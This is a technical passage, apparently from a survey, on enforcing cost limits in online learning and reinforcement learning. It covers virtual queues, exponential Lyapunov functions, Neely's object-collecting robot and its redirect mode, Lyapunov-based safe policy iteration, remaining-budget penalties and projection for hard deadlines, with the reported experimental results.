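The proof is short. Sinha and Vaze first rescale the functions so that neither the cost advantage over the benchmark nor the violation can exceed 1/2 in any round. The growth of the Lyapunov function plus the regret is then at most the regret of gradient descent on the combined cost. The benchmark has no positive violation, so the price adds nothing to its cost. A standard bound for gradient descent gives

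e^(λQ(t)) − 1 + Regret(t) ≤ √t · λe^(λQ(t)) + √t

Since λ√t is at most 1/2, the first term on the right is at most half of the exponential on the left. Rearranging gives

½e^(λQ(t)) + Regret(t) ≤ √t + 1

The exponential is positive, so regret is at most √t + 1. Regret is also at least −t/2, so the exponential is at most of order t, which limits Q(T) to order √T·log T.

With a quadratic Lyapunov function, the same steps give regret of order √T only if the violation bound rises to order T^(3/4), which was the best earlier rate without the Slater condition. A learner that breaks its constraints can beat the benchmark by as much as T/2 in total, and a weight on violations that grows in proportion to Q takes a long time to outweigh this gain. The exponential weight doubles with every 1.4√T units of violation, so it outweighs the gain after order log T doublings.

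This bound is nearly the best possible in general. Sinha and Vaze prove that for every algorithm there is a problem, with at least as many dimensions as rounds, on which regret and positive violation are both at least of order √T. The bound is still loose at realistic lengths, at about 40% of the largest possible violation after 10,000 rounds and about 6% after a million. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) shows how to trade performance for safety. For smooth functions, for example, accepting regret of order T^(3/4) reduces the violation to order T^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors.

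Sinha and Vaze tested the 2024 algorithm on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. A small neural network learned to recognise legitimate transactions, under the constraint that it assign every fraudulent transaction a high probability of fraud. It started from random weights and learned from one transaction at a time. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0.5 for guessing, was about 0.92. The constraint violation also grew more slowly as time went on. However, the theorem does not cover neural networks, whose cost functions are not convex, and Sinha and Vaze did not run a competing method.

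### Runs without a known end

The 2024 algorithm needs to know T in advance, and its bound on violations is weak early in a run. For a run of a million rounds, it exceeds the largest possible violation for roughly the first 40,000. Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, let λ shrink over time instead. To keep the Lyapunov function from falling as a result, they scale the counter up in every round:

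Q(t) = (λ_{t−1}/λ_t) · Q(t−1) + max[g_t(x_t), 0]

Old violations thus count for more as time passes. At every time t, regret is of order √t, and so is positive violation up to logarithmic factors, so the guarantee suits an agent that runs with no planned end. However, the logarithmic factors are so large that the explicit bound on violations does not fall below the largest possible value until about four million rounds.

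These worst-case bounds do not account for regularity in the environment. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, designed a primal-dual algorithm that looks for slow drift, cycles and sudden switches in the constraints. On real data, it reduced positive violation by up to 53% compared with methods that do not account for such patterns. But their analysis assumes that a single decision satisfies the constraint in every round by the same margin.

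### Random constraints without slack

A counter that never falls does not work when the constraint holds only on average. Even if the delivery robot always takes the back streets, it has a collision in 10% of its shifts (again assuming at most one per shift). If the counter records actual collisions, each one adds 0.8, so the counter and the weight on collisions rise forever, although the robot's average of 0.1 collisions per shift is well within its limit of 0.2.

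For random constraints, drift-plus-penalty therefore uses an ordinary queue. The standard analysis relies on the Slater condition, and its bound on total violation, of order √T/δ, becomes useless as the slack δ approaches zero. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, remove the condition by deducting a small amount R_t from the queue in every round:

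Q_{t+1} = Q_t + g_t(x_t) − R_t

The algorithm combines this queue with an exponential Lyapunov function and sets the deduction R_t to cancel the term in the proof that would otherwise let the queue grow too fast. The total violation is the final queue plus all the deductions, so larger deductions keep the queue shorter but leave more violation out of it. With this choice of R_t, expected regret is of order √T and expected violation is of order √T·log T, and similar bounds hold with high probability. The algorithm does not require T in advance.

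The result also covers problems in which no finite multiplier is high enough to enforce the constraint. For example, a learner might choose x between 0 and 1 and receive x as its reward, under the constraint x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 is allowed. But for any multiplier λ above 1/2, the learner does best with x = 1/(2λ), because the square of a small number is much smaller than the number.

For random constraints, this guarantee again applies to net violation. When the constraints can change arbitrarily and the benchmark must satisfy every one of them, a version of the algorithm that sums only positive violations achieves the same rates without letting later caution cancel earlier violations.

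*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees for CMDPs without allowing cancellation or assuming the Slater condition. If the constraints come from fixed distributions, regret and positive violation are of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. If the constraints can change arbitrarily between episodes, violation still grows more slowly than T, but the reward guarantee is only relative to a fraction of what an unconstrained agent could earn.

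These results also apply to the delivery robot with a limit of 0.1 collisions per shift. Its total violation can never return to zero, but the violation per shift shrinks towards zero as the robot learns.

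## A robot that learns with virtual queues and gets trapped

The drift-plus-penalty rule compares only the rewards and costs of the current step, so it can fail when an action causes harm later. Suppose an agent chooses between a fast and a slow route at every odd step. The fast route earns 1, the slow one earns 0.5, and neither costs anything at that step. At the next step the agent has no choice, and it incurs a cost of 1 if it took the fast route and nothing if it took the slow one. With a limit of 0.25 on average cost, the agent should take each route half the time. But the rule multiplies each route's immediate cost by the queue length, and both costs are zero, so it picks the fast route however long the queue has become. The average cost is 0.5, and the queue reaches about 250 after 1,000 steps.

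The basic theorem excludes such cases, but some applications use the one-step rule anyway. *RCCDA* (2025), which presents a method for deciding when to update a machine learning model as its data change, acknowledges that the method's greedy decisions only approximate the best policy over the whole run.

### Planning over frames or whole policies

One remedy is to plan over many slots at a time. *Stochastic Optimization for Markov Modulated Networks* applies it to a base station with a few users whose data is urgent and many whose data can wait. The backlog of urgent data is a state that carries over from slot to slot. At the end of every slot, with a small probability φ, the station drops all waiting urgent packets, resetting the backlog to zero. The slots between two resets form a frame, which lasts 1/φ slots on average. At the start of each frame, the controller fixes the queue lengths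 as weights and looks for the policy with the lowest expected drift-plus-penalty total over the frame. In the two-route example, a frame that covers both steps would include the delayed cost.

If the controller solves this planning problem exactly, its performance gap is at most of order 1/(φV), apart from the packets lost in resets. Halving φ halves the bound on those losses, but V must then double to keep the same gap, which roughly doubles the bound on the queues. Planning also becomes exponentially harder as the number of urgent users grows. But resets end any bad situation after 1/φ slots on average. Triple-Q benefits similarly because each of its episodes starts afresh.

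*Adaptive Utility Optimization for Stochastic Renewal Systems* (Neely, 2026) develops a related idea for consecutive tasks of varying length. The controller comes within order ε of the best performance over any block of at least 1/ε² tasks with constant probabilities, even if the probabilities changed without notice just before the block. No algorithm can adapt at a faster rate in general. However, the result assumes that the options for each task do not depend on earlier choices, so it does not cover a robot whose position carries over from one task to the next.

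The algorithm in *Online Learning in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Yu and Neely, 2017) chooses a whole policy in every slot instead of a single action. The paper's example is a data centre whose servers can be active, idle or starting up, and where the electricity price becomes known only after each decision. The algorithm treats each server as if it immediately reached the long-run mix of states that its policy would produce. Every policy then has a single average cost, and the problem no longer has states. The policies change only slightly from slot to slot, so the real servers stay close to the assumed mix. Regret and net violation are both of order √T.

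This algorithm requires the transition probabilities. The theorem also assumes that, after some fixed number of steps, a server could be in any of its states, whatever policies it has followed. Taken literally, this condition fails in the data centre, because a server whose policy is to stay active never becomes idle again.

In *A Reinforcement Learning Formulation of the Lyapunov Optimization*, Bae, Han and Sung (2020) use a neural network to do the planning. They design the reward so that maximising it also keeps the queues stable.

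### A robot that collects objects

*Opportunistic Learning for Markov Decision Systems with Application to Smart Robots* (Neely, 2024) gives a method for choosing one action at a time while still taking the future into account. The test case is a simulated robot that moves between 20 cells, one of which is its home base. In every time slot, each of the other cells contains an object with probability 1/2, and the object's value is random. The robot earns an object's value by picking it up, but must take the object home before collecting another. Its basic state consists of its cell and whether it is carrying an object, so there are 40 basic states. The robot sees the current value of every object and knows where each move leads, but it does not know the probabilities of the values.

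A robot following the ordinary one-step rule would never bring an object home, because no step of the trip gives a reward. If moving used power, the rule would make the robot stand still.

The best objects, worth up to 20, appear in cell 9, ten steps from home. Objects in cell 16, three steps from home, are worth up to 4, and all others at most 1. Neely calculated the average reward per slot for two simple rules, using the best thresholds for someone who knows these probabilities. Waiting in cell 16 for an object worth more than 1.68 earns 0.336 per slot. Waiting in cell 9 for one worth more than 12.69 earns 0.6679. At the threshold of 12.69, the expected gain from waiting one more slot for a better object equals the average reward per slot.

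### The virtual system and its balance queues

Neely's method runs a virtual system alongside the real robot. In the virtual system, the controller directly chooses the share of time π_i to spend in each state i. Without further constraints, it would spend all its time in cell 9 with empty hands and collect valuable objects without ever carrying one home. Neely therefore requires that, on average, the virtual system is in each state exactly as often as its actions lead there. A queue for each state j enforces this balance:

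Q_j(t+1) = Q_j(t) + π_j(t) − Σ π_i(t)·p_ij

where p_ij is the probability that the action last chosen for state i leads to state j. Because the constraint is an equality, these queues have no floor at zero and can become negative. A limit on power has an ordinary virtual queue, Z.

In each slot, the controller first adjusts the shares π without looking at the new objects. (Otherwise it could place itself wherever a valuable object had just appeared, which no real robot can do.) A weight α keeps the shares from changing too fast. The controller then looks at the objects and chooses an action for each of the 40 states, including the 39 that the robot is not in. Each action maximises

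V × (value collected) − Z × (power used) + Q_next

where Q_next is the queue of the state to which the action leads. The real robot carries out the action chosen for its current state.

The last term adds the foresight that the ordinary rule lacks. If the virtual system spends more time in a state than its moves account for, that state's queue grows, and moves towards it become more attractive. The queues come to act like a value function, a table of how much future reward each state offers. With V = 5, for example, the robot in cell 9 adds 5 times an object's value to the queue for carrying it to the next cell, then compares the sum with the queue for waiting empty-handed. These two queues must differ by about 63 to reproduce the best threshold of 12.69.

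### Performance with and without a power limit

Neely ran the method for a million slots with V = 5 and α = 1,000. In a second test, each move used one unit of power, or two if the robot was carrying an object, and average power could not exceed 0.9.

| | Tuned rule for cell 9 | Virtual system | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward without a power limit | 0.6679 | 0.6672 | 0.6604 |
| Reward with the limit | 0.5581 | 0.5693 | 0.5559 |
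| Power used with the limit | 0.9000 | 0.8996 | 0.8859 |

Without the power limit, the real robot earned about 1% less than the tuned rule, even though its average includes the time it spent learning. The virtual system spent 22.4% of its time waiting empty-handed in cell 9, the same share as under the tuned rule. With the limit, the tuned rule saves power by accepting only objects worth more than 17.2, which raises its average wait from 5.5 to 14.3 slots. The real robot stayed within the limit and earned almost as much as the tuned rule. However, the method is sensitive to its settings. With α = 25 and no power limit, the robot earned less than 0.01 per slot, and the simulations gave good results only when α exceeded the number of basic states.

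The queue Z records the virtual system's power use, not the robot's, so the inequality that bounds average cost in every run of the basic method doesn't apply to the robot. If the robot spent its time in different states from the virtual system, it could exceed its power limit indefinitely without lengthening the queue.

### What Neely proved and what remains a conjecture

Neely proved that, in the virtual system, reward, cost limits and balance all come within order ε of their targets after about 1/ε² slots, if V is of order 1/ε, α is 1/ε² and the problem has suitable Lagrange multipliers. This is the same rate as for basic drift-plus-penalty. It depends on the number of basic states but not on the number of possible object values.

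Neely also proved that when the two systems are in the same state, they have the same probability of moving to any other state and the same expected cost. Their long-run averages will agree only if they also spend the same share of time in each state, which Neely conjectures they do under additional assumptions.

The informal argument is that the real robot enters and leaves each state equally often, to within one visit, and the virtual system's queues make it satisfy the same balance. If the actions in use allow travel from every state to every other, only one set of shares satisfies the balance, so both systems must have it. But if some states are cut off from the rest, several sets of shares can satisfy the balance.

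### Trapped in cell 20

Neely tested the method with other rewards by raising the maximum value in cell 16 from 4 to as much as 10. With a maximum of 8, the robot learned to visit cell 16, wait briefly for a good object and otherwise walk on to cell 9. The virtual system matched the best of three tuned rules at every value tested. The real robot kept up with the virtual system until the maximum reached 8.5, but fell far behind at 9, 9.5 and 10.

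At 9, cell 16 had become so rewarding that the virtual system hardly ever left the four cells between there and home. The real robot spent 98.8% of its time standing empty-handed in cell 20 and earned almost nothing.

The robot could have left cell 20 at any time, but it stayed because it had never learned a useful action there. The virtual system correctly spent almost no time in cell 20, which was not worth visiting. A state's queue changes only to the extent that the virtual system spends time in that state or moves into it, so the queues for cell 20 and its neighbours had almost stopped changing while their values still led the robot to stay. The real robot rarely entered cell 20, but a single visit was enough to trap it.

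This behaviour is consistent with what Neely proved. The robot took the action that the virtual system had chosen for cell 20, and standing still satisfies the balance equations. An operator who watched only the virtual system would have seen excellent results. Since the robot gets trapped at a random time, its average reward differs between simulations.

### The redirect mode

Neely's fix compares the real and virtual systems while they run. The robot keeps a running average of the fraction of time it spends in each state, giving the latest slot a weight of 1/1,000. If the average for its current state exceeds 10% while the virtual system's average for that state is below 0.001%, the robot ignores its instructions, takes a direct path home, and then resumes normal operation. With this redirect mode, the real robot matched the virtual system at every value tested. The power-limit experiment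 also used this mode.

A robot that enters a new state and stays there needs a little over 100 slots to reach the 10% detection threshold. The threshold would also miss some traps. For example, a robot that endlessly circled through 20 states would spend only 5% of its time in each.

The repair also requires the designer to know a way back to a chosen state from wherever the robot gets stuck. Neely notes that the redirect can be any sequence of actions that reaches that state in finite expected time. Supplying one is easy on a map of 20 cells but impossible after an AI agent makes an irreversible mistake. Neely's suggestion for proving the conjecture has a similar requirement, because it would force the system back to one state with a small probability in every slot, much like the resets of 2009.

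### Other ways to avoid the trap

Neely also tested a method without queues, which directly estimates the future reward from each basic state. In tests without a power limit, it performed about as well as the virtual system and the redirected robot at every value tested. It probably needed no redirect mode because it updates all 40 estimates in every slot, including those for states the robot rarely visits. Neely points out that this method cannot handle limits on average cost. A designer could add an adjustable penalty for power use, as in the Lagrangian method, but Neely did not test that combination.

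The state-augmented algorithm of Yu and colleagues, which adds the accumulated violation to the agent's state, has guarantees that bound the rewards and costs the agent actually incurs. A permanently stranded robot would lose reward in proportion to time, which the theorem rules out with high probability in long runs. But the algorithm requires a finite number of states, so it could not treat the objects' continuous values as part of the state. It also needs far more computation. With 40 states, 10 actions and a million steps, the bound on its computation is on the order of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, ignoring constant factors.

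That guarantee assumes a weakly communicating environment. Apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other under some policy. Lagrangian methods for long-run averages rely on similar conditions. The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues concerns discounted rewards, which give little weight to the distant future. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves a zero duality gap for average rewards in weakly communicating environments. The proof fails in environments with several regions that the agent cannot leave, and the paper leaves open whether the gap is zero there.

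## Limits enforced within a run: Lyapunov functions over states and remaining budgets

A virtual queue records only costs that the agent has already incurred, so it could not steer the agent away from the fast route in the two-route task. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) instead use a Lyapunov function that assigns each state x an upper bound L(x) on the average cost the agent will incur from x to the end of the episode.

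The two methods share a name because both replace a requirement on a whole run with an inequality for a single step. The Lyapunov function in drift-plus-penalty depends on the queues, which depend on the past, while the one here depends on the agent's current state.

### An allowance for the rest of the episode

Write c(x) for the cost of a step in state x, and b for the limit on expected cost per episode. L must never be negative, must be zero once the episode has ended, and must be at most b in the starting state. A policy is then acceptable if, in every state x,

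c(x) + E[L(next state)] ≤ L(x)

L(x) works like an allowance. The cost of the present step, plus the average allowance that the agent will need in the next state, must fit within the present one. Adding up these inequalities over an episode cancels the intermediate values of L, much as summing the queue updates cancelled the intermediate queue lengths, and leaves

expected total cost ≤ L(start) ≤ b

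To find a suitable L, Chow and colleagues start from a baseline policy that already meets the limit. The baseline's own expected future cost satisfies the inequality exactly, but using it as L would leave little room for improvement. No change could increase the expected future cost in any state, even if the baseline stayed far below the limit. They therefore add an auxiliary cost e(x) ≥ 0 to every step when they calculate L:

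L(x) = expected sum of c + e from x to the end of the episode, under the baseline

The baseline now satisfies the inequality in each state with e(x) to spare, and a new policy may use up this margin. In the simplest version, e is a constant equal to the baseline's slack divided by the expected number of steps in an episode, which makes L(start) exactly b.

Their algorithm, safe policy iteration, repeats three steps:

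1. Calculate L from the current policy.
2. Among all policies that satisfy the inequality in every state, choose actions that maximise reward, judging the future by the current policy's expected rewards.
3. Make the result the new baseline.

If the first policy meets the limit, every later one does too. A safe baseline has zero or positive slack, so a suitable L exists. The baseline satisfies the inequality, so step 2 always has at least one candidate. The policy that step 2 selects satisfies the inequality in every state, so its expected cost is at most L(start), and it can serve as the next baseline. Reward never falls from one policy to the next, because keeping the old policy is always an option. Primal-dual methods lack these guarantees during training, when the multiplier may still be far too low.

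### The two-route task again

If each pair of steps in the two-route task counts as one episode, the limit becomes 0.5 per episode. The fast route leads to a state with cost 1 and the slow route to a harmless one, and the best policy takes each route half the time.

The safest baseline always takes the slow route. It has a slack of 0.5 over two steps, so e = 0.25. L is then 1.25 in the costly state, 0.25 in the harmless one and 0.5 at the start. If the agent takes the fast route with probability p, the inequality at the start is

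1.25p + 0.25(1 − p) ≤ 0.5

which allows p up to 1/4. With this policy as the new baseline, the slack is 0.25, e is 0.125 and p can rise to 3/8.

| Baseline's probability of the fast route | Expected cost | e per step | Highest probability allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| 0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.03125 | 0.46875 |

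The policy approaches the optimum without ever exceeding the limit. Each update uses only half the remaining slack because the other half goes to the second step, where the agent has no choice.

How far an update can change p depends heavily on how the auxiliary cost is spread over the states. Placing all of it at the start would allow p = 1/2 after a single update. Chow and colleagues also consider choosing e to maximize its sum over all states, hoping to admit more policies. This puts the whole margin in the state that the baseline visits least. With a baseline of p = 1/4, that is the costly state, where the agent has no choice, so p would stay at 1/4 forever.

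Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted policies include an optimal one if the baseline is close enough to it, but the condition is very strict. Suppose episodes last at most T steps, each step costs at most c_max, and the action probabilities of the baseline and the optimal policy differ by at most q in any state (measured by total variation distance). The baseline then needs a slack of at least 2T²·c_max·q. But a difference of q can change the expected cost by at most T²·c_max·q. If the optimal policy uses up the whole limit, the baseline therefore has at most half the slack it needs, unless it is already optimal. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their practical algorithms are not guaranteed to find an optimal policy, but report that the results are often close to optimal.

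### The safe baseline

The method's main restriction is that it needs a safe baseline. Chow and colleagues suggest the policy with the lowest possible cost, which is safe whenever any policy is. This policy is easy to find if the designer knows the transition probabilities and costs, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment would first have to learn which actions are harmful. If the baseline has no slack, e is zero. A delivery robot with a limit of 0.1 collisions per shift could then never leave the back streets, which is the correct behavior in this case.

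Knowing one safe policy is not enough either. In the two-route task, the inequality uses the value of L in the costly state, which an agent that has always taken the slow route has never visited. If the agent wrongly assumed that both states were harmless, L would be 0.25 in each, and the inequality would hold for every p. The first update would then select the fast route every time, at a cost of 1, twice the limit.

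The guarantee limits expected cost, but a designer can also use it to limit a probability. Chow and colleagues add one bit to the state to record whether the agent has entered a dangerous region, and count a cost only at the first entry. The expected cost is then the probability of entering the region during the episode. For a delivery robot, a shift with twenty collisions would count the same as a shift with one, so the limit would apply to the share of shifts with any collision.

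### Experiments in a grid world

Chow and colleagues tested the method on a board of 25 × 25 squares. The agent has to reach a destination in as few moves as possible, with a limit on how often it is on an obstacle. Each move has a 5% chance of going to a random neighbouring square. In the standard setting, obstacles cover 30% of the board, and the agent may be on an obstacle at most five times on average in an episode of up to 200 steps.

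In the first set of tests, the algorithms had access to all the probabilities, and the share of obstacles ranged from zero to one half. Safe policy iteration stayed within the limit and performed well at every density. A variant based on value iteration also stayed within the limit, but its performance worsened as obstacles became more common. The Lagrangian method came close to the best reward in most settings but exceeded the limit at high densities, which Chow and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

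Simpler ways to turn the limit into a rule for each step, such as giving every step an equal share of the total, produced policies that were safe but hardly better than the initial one. With equal shares, an agent can't cross one obstacle to avoid a long detour, even if it meets no others. The Lyapunov function allows such a crossing as long as the expected total stays within the limit.

A linear program finds the exact optimum when the probabilities are known, but it took over 9,500 seconds on a 60 × 60 board. Safe policy iteration took about 1,500 seconds (about 60 iterations of 25 seconds each), and the value-iteration variant took about 5,000.

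In the second set of tests, neural networks learned from experience under limits of 1 and 5, using either the agent's position or an image of the board as input. Once a Lyapunov-based algorithm had found a safe policy, all its later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian agents often earned less reward, violated the limit more during training and depended heavily on their starting conditions. Most of these agents used a fixed multiplier chosen by an extensive search, but a version that learned its multiplier did no better.

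These learning agents began with a randomised policy instead of a safe one to make the task harder. The theorem therefore did not apply initially, but the results show that the method can recover from an unsafe start, at least in a small world.

### Continuous control and neural networks

For a robot with continuous positions and motor commands, the inequality would have to hold in infinitely many states. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) proposes two ways around this problem.

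One approach averages the inequality over the states in a sample of recent experience and restricts each update of the neural network accordingly. This is practical, but the safety proof requires the inequality to hold in every state, and the averaged version does not enforce that. The averaged constraint is also the same one used in constrained policy optimization (CPO), an earlier method that does not use a Lyapunov function.

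The other way adds a safety layer to the network. The network proposes an action a, and the layer replaces it with the nearest action that satisfies the inequality. If g is the direction in which the expected future cost rises fastest near the baseline's action a_B, the layer's output is

a − μ·g, where μ = max[(g·(a − a_B) − e)/(g·g), 0]

If the proposed action is acceptable, μ is zero and the layer leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the layer moves the action just far enough to make it acceptable. μ is a Lagrange multiplier for this small problem, and the layer recomputes it in every state instead of adjusting it slowly over many episodes.

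The researchers compared these methods with a Lagrangian method in four simulated tasks, using two standard training algorithms, DDPG and PPO. A cheetah-like robot had to run without going too fast, a point had to circle without leaving a strip, and, in separate tasks, a point and a four-legged "ant" had to collect apples and avoid bombs. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and tuned every method by grid search.

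| Task | Limit on average cost | Lagrangian method with DDPG | Lagrangian method with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 50 of 200 steps above the speed limit | Less reward | Exceeded the limit in training |
| Circling point | 7 of 65 steps outside the strip | Much more reward, more violations | About equal |
| Point with bombs | 4 bombs (DDPG) or 2 (PPO) in 15 steps | Less reward | Exceeded the limit in training |
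| Ant with bombs | 10 bombs (DDPG) or 5 (PPO) in up to 500 steps | Less reward | Exceeded the limit in training |

"Less reward" means significantly less than at least one of the Lyapunov-based methods. These methods soon brought the cost below the limit, while the Lagrangian method's cost kept moving around it. The Lyapunov-based method with the safety layer often learned faster and violated the limit less than the one without it. This is the more informative comparison because the version without the layer is close to CPO. The Lagrangian method was the textbook version, and Stooke and colleagues showed how to damp its oscillations a year later.

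In a harder test, indoor navigation, a simulated robot with a noisy laser scanner had to reach goals 5 to 10 metres away while keeping the total impact energy of its collisions within a limit. The Lyapunov-based methods did this more often than the Lagrangian method, whose robot tended to zigzag. But at the end of training, every method, including the Lyapunov-based ones, still exceeded the limit on average. The researchers attribute this to approximation errors, the randomness of the task and a limit that was too strict. They then ran the version with the safety layer on a real robot, which travelled 500 metres through an office with narrow corridors and people walking about. It avoided obstacles reliably, and several times it stayed still when it could not find a clear path.

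Small errors matter because the proof adds up one inequality per step. If each inequality can be wrong by up to u, the expected cost over T steps, ignoring discounting, can exceed the limit by up to T·u. For the cheetah, an error of 0.1 per step could put the expected cost 20 above the limit of 50. The errors come from the networks that estimate future costs, from treating curved functions as straight lines near the current policy, and from averaging over states.

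The 2019 paper suggests two fixes. If an update produces an unsafe policy, the algorithm can ignore reward and reduce only the cost until the policy is safe again. The designer can also tighten the limit by a fixed percentage, the same method that gives Triple-Q zero net violation. So with neural networks, the Lyapunov method also needs a safety margin that the designer must find by experiment.

Later work has not removed this difficulty. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), a key challenge for an agent without a model of its environment is estimating how the Lyapunov function changes as the system moves. The test beds in the review's overview of Lyapunov methods include grid worlds, simulated robots, a quadcopter simulator and a simulated microgrid. Some recent methods add the Lyapunov condition to the reward as a penalty. This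 makes training easier, but an agent can then accept the penalty if an unsafe action brings enough reward, as it can with an ordinary multiplier.

### A remaining budget as part of the state

Even an exact Lyapunov function of this kind does not protect an individual run. It depends on the agent's state, and if that state contains no record of past costs, the agent behaves the same regardless of how much cost it has already incurred. The example of Castellano and colleagues showed that enforcing a limit on every run requires memory of those costs.

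Sootla and colleagues supply this memory by adding the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at the limit b and changes after every step:

new z = (z − cost)/γ

Here γ is the discount factor for costs. If γ is 1, the budget falls by each cost and never rises. Since costs cannot be negative, a run that exceeds its budget at any point still exceeds it at the end, so the limit on the total is equivalent to requiring z ≥ 0 at every step. If γ is below 1, later costs count for less, and the unspent budget grows. With γ = 0.99, it is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps with no cost, so a discounted limit permits more harm late in a run than early.

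The method then gives the agent its usual reward while z is at least zero, and a large penalty n at every step instead once z is negative. This leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without constraints. Because the agent observes its remaining budget, it can learn to become more careful as the budget runs out. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let their agent observe its multipliers for a similar purpose, but Sootla and colleagues argue that the remaining budget measures risk during an episode more directly.

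In theory, the penalty should be infinite. Sootla and colleagues prove that for any finite penalty n, an optimal policy needs only the ordinary state and z as inputs, and that as n grows, the optimal values approach those of the infinite-penalty problem. In a deterministic environment, the infinite-penalty problem has the same optimal policies as the original constrained problem.

In a random environment, the size of the collision penalty n matters. Suppose the delivery robot has a budget of zero collisions, has at most one collision per shift, and loses n points in total for a collision. A market shift is worth 12 − 0.5n, a back-street shift is worth 8 − 0.1n, and a day in the depot is worth 0.

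| Penalty n | Best choice | Shifts with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Market | 50% |
| Between 10 and 80 | Back streets | 10% |
| Above 80 | Stay in the depot | None |

A finite penalty deducts a fixed amount for exceeding the budget, so the agent will still take a risk if the reward is high enough. If the agent can work without risk, any sufficiently large penalty n leads it to do so, and the designer doesn't have to find an exact value as with a fixed Lagrange multiplier. When all work carries some risk, a limit that must hold on every run keeps the robot in its depot.

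The method is a wrapper around the environment, so it needs no new learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues applied it to three algorithms that learn without a model of the environment and two that use one. They found that a policy trained with one budget can work with other budgets, and that starting each training episode with a random budget produces a single policy for a range of limits. An operator could then change the limit without retraining the agent.

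In the simulated-car test, at most one outcome in a hundred had any safety cost, but the average over all outcomes was 0.22, so the average among those rare cases was at least 22. The theorem covers the optimal policy for an infinite penalty, and a trained network with a finite penalty only approximates that policy.

The guarantee also does not cover training, when the agent learns to respect its budget by exceeding it. The method of Chow and colleagues starts from a safe policy and keeps every later policy safe, but only in expectation. The method of Sootla and colleagues doesn't need a safe policy to start from, but it sets no limit on the harm the agent may do before it has learned.

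### A floor for the budget, no ceiling for the queue

A remaining budget and a virtual queue both summarise past costs in one number that the agent can use during a run, but they behave differently at the extremes.

| | Remaining budget (undiscounted) | Virtual queue |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The whole limit for the run | Zero |
| After a harmless step | Unchanged | Shorter, but never below zero |
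| After a harmful step | Lower by the full cost | Longer by the excess over the limit per step |
| Worst case | At zero, any further cost brings a prohibitive penalty | No upper limit in general |

The agent that can act or wait, with a limit of one action in four steps, has a budget of 25 actions over 100 steps. With a large enough penalty, a well-trained agent never takes a 26th action. But the drift-plus-penalty agent acts 28 times with V = 3 and at all 100 steps with V = 100.

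The queue in that example is bounded only because the reward for acting is bounded. If each action earned a reward of 1,000 instead, the agent with V = 3 would act until its queue reached 3,000. A queue penalizes harm, but a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty at any given queue length. With a budget, an infinite penalty can rule out further harm once the budget is empty, regardless of the reward.

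But a budget does not control when the agent spends it. If all actions earn the same reward, the agent may as well take all 25 in the first 25 steps. Budgets also need a fixed period. If the operator renews the budget every 100 steps, the agent could act 25 times at the end of one period and 25 times at the start of the next, for 50 actions in a row. A queue has no such boundaries, so it suits an agent that runs indefinitely and whose costs are harmful only when they accumulate.

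### Peak limits and projection

Neither a total budget nor a queue is enough when a limit must hold at every step. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (Zhang and Mo, 2026) studies several sensors that share a radio link to a controller, for example in a power grid or a remotely operated machine. The age A_i of sensor i's information is the time since the controller's last fresh sample from that sensor. This age must never exceed the sensor's deadline D_i.

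In every slot, the scheduler divides the link's time among the sensors. In the simplest case, if sensor i receives a share x_i and its channel has quality p_i between 0 and 1, its age changes to

new A_i = 1 + (1 − p_i·x_i)·A_i

Requiring the new age to be at most D_i and solving for the share gives

p_i·x_i ≥ (A_i + 1 − D_i)/A_i

The deadline sets a minimum share for each sensor. The scheduler has the ages and channel qualities before it acts, so it can calculate the set of safe divisions in every slot.

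The algorithm proposes a division based on past losses, moves it to the nearest point in the safe set, which is called projection, and carries out the result. After observing the loss, it forms the next proposal by taking a gradient step from the division it actually used. For example, if two sensors with perfect channels have reached their deadlines of 5 and 2, they need shares of at least 0.2 and 0.5. Projection then changes a proposal of 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.2 and 0.8.

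Because no deadline is ever missed in this model, a virtual queue that records missed deadlines stays at zero. Zhang and Mo keep such a queue only as a certificate that the limits have held. The queue does not affect the schedule, and projection alone keeps the system safe. Regret over T slots, measured against any fixed division that would have been safe in every slot, is at most of order √T, even if an adversary controls the channels. No algorithm can do better in general.

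Zhang and Mo tested the scheduler with four sensors on a simulated channel designed to trap other methods. The scheduler missed no deadlines in ten runs with different random seeds.

| Scheduler | Slots with a missed deadline |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the safe set | 0% |
| Drift-plus-penalty | 1.65% |
| Gradient descent without projection | 41.3% |
| Fixed rotation | 63.6% |
| Always favouring the sensor furthest behind | 64.0% |

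Drift-plus-penalty was by far the best of the methods without projection. Whether 1.65% is acceptable depends on the application. Zhang and Mo point out that a single missed deadline can trip a circuit breaker, and even a small bound on total violations cannot rule this out.

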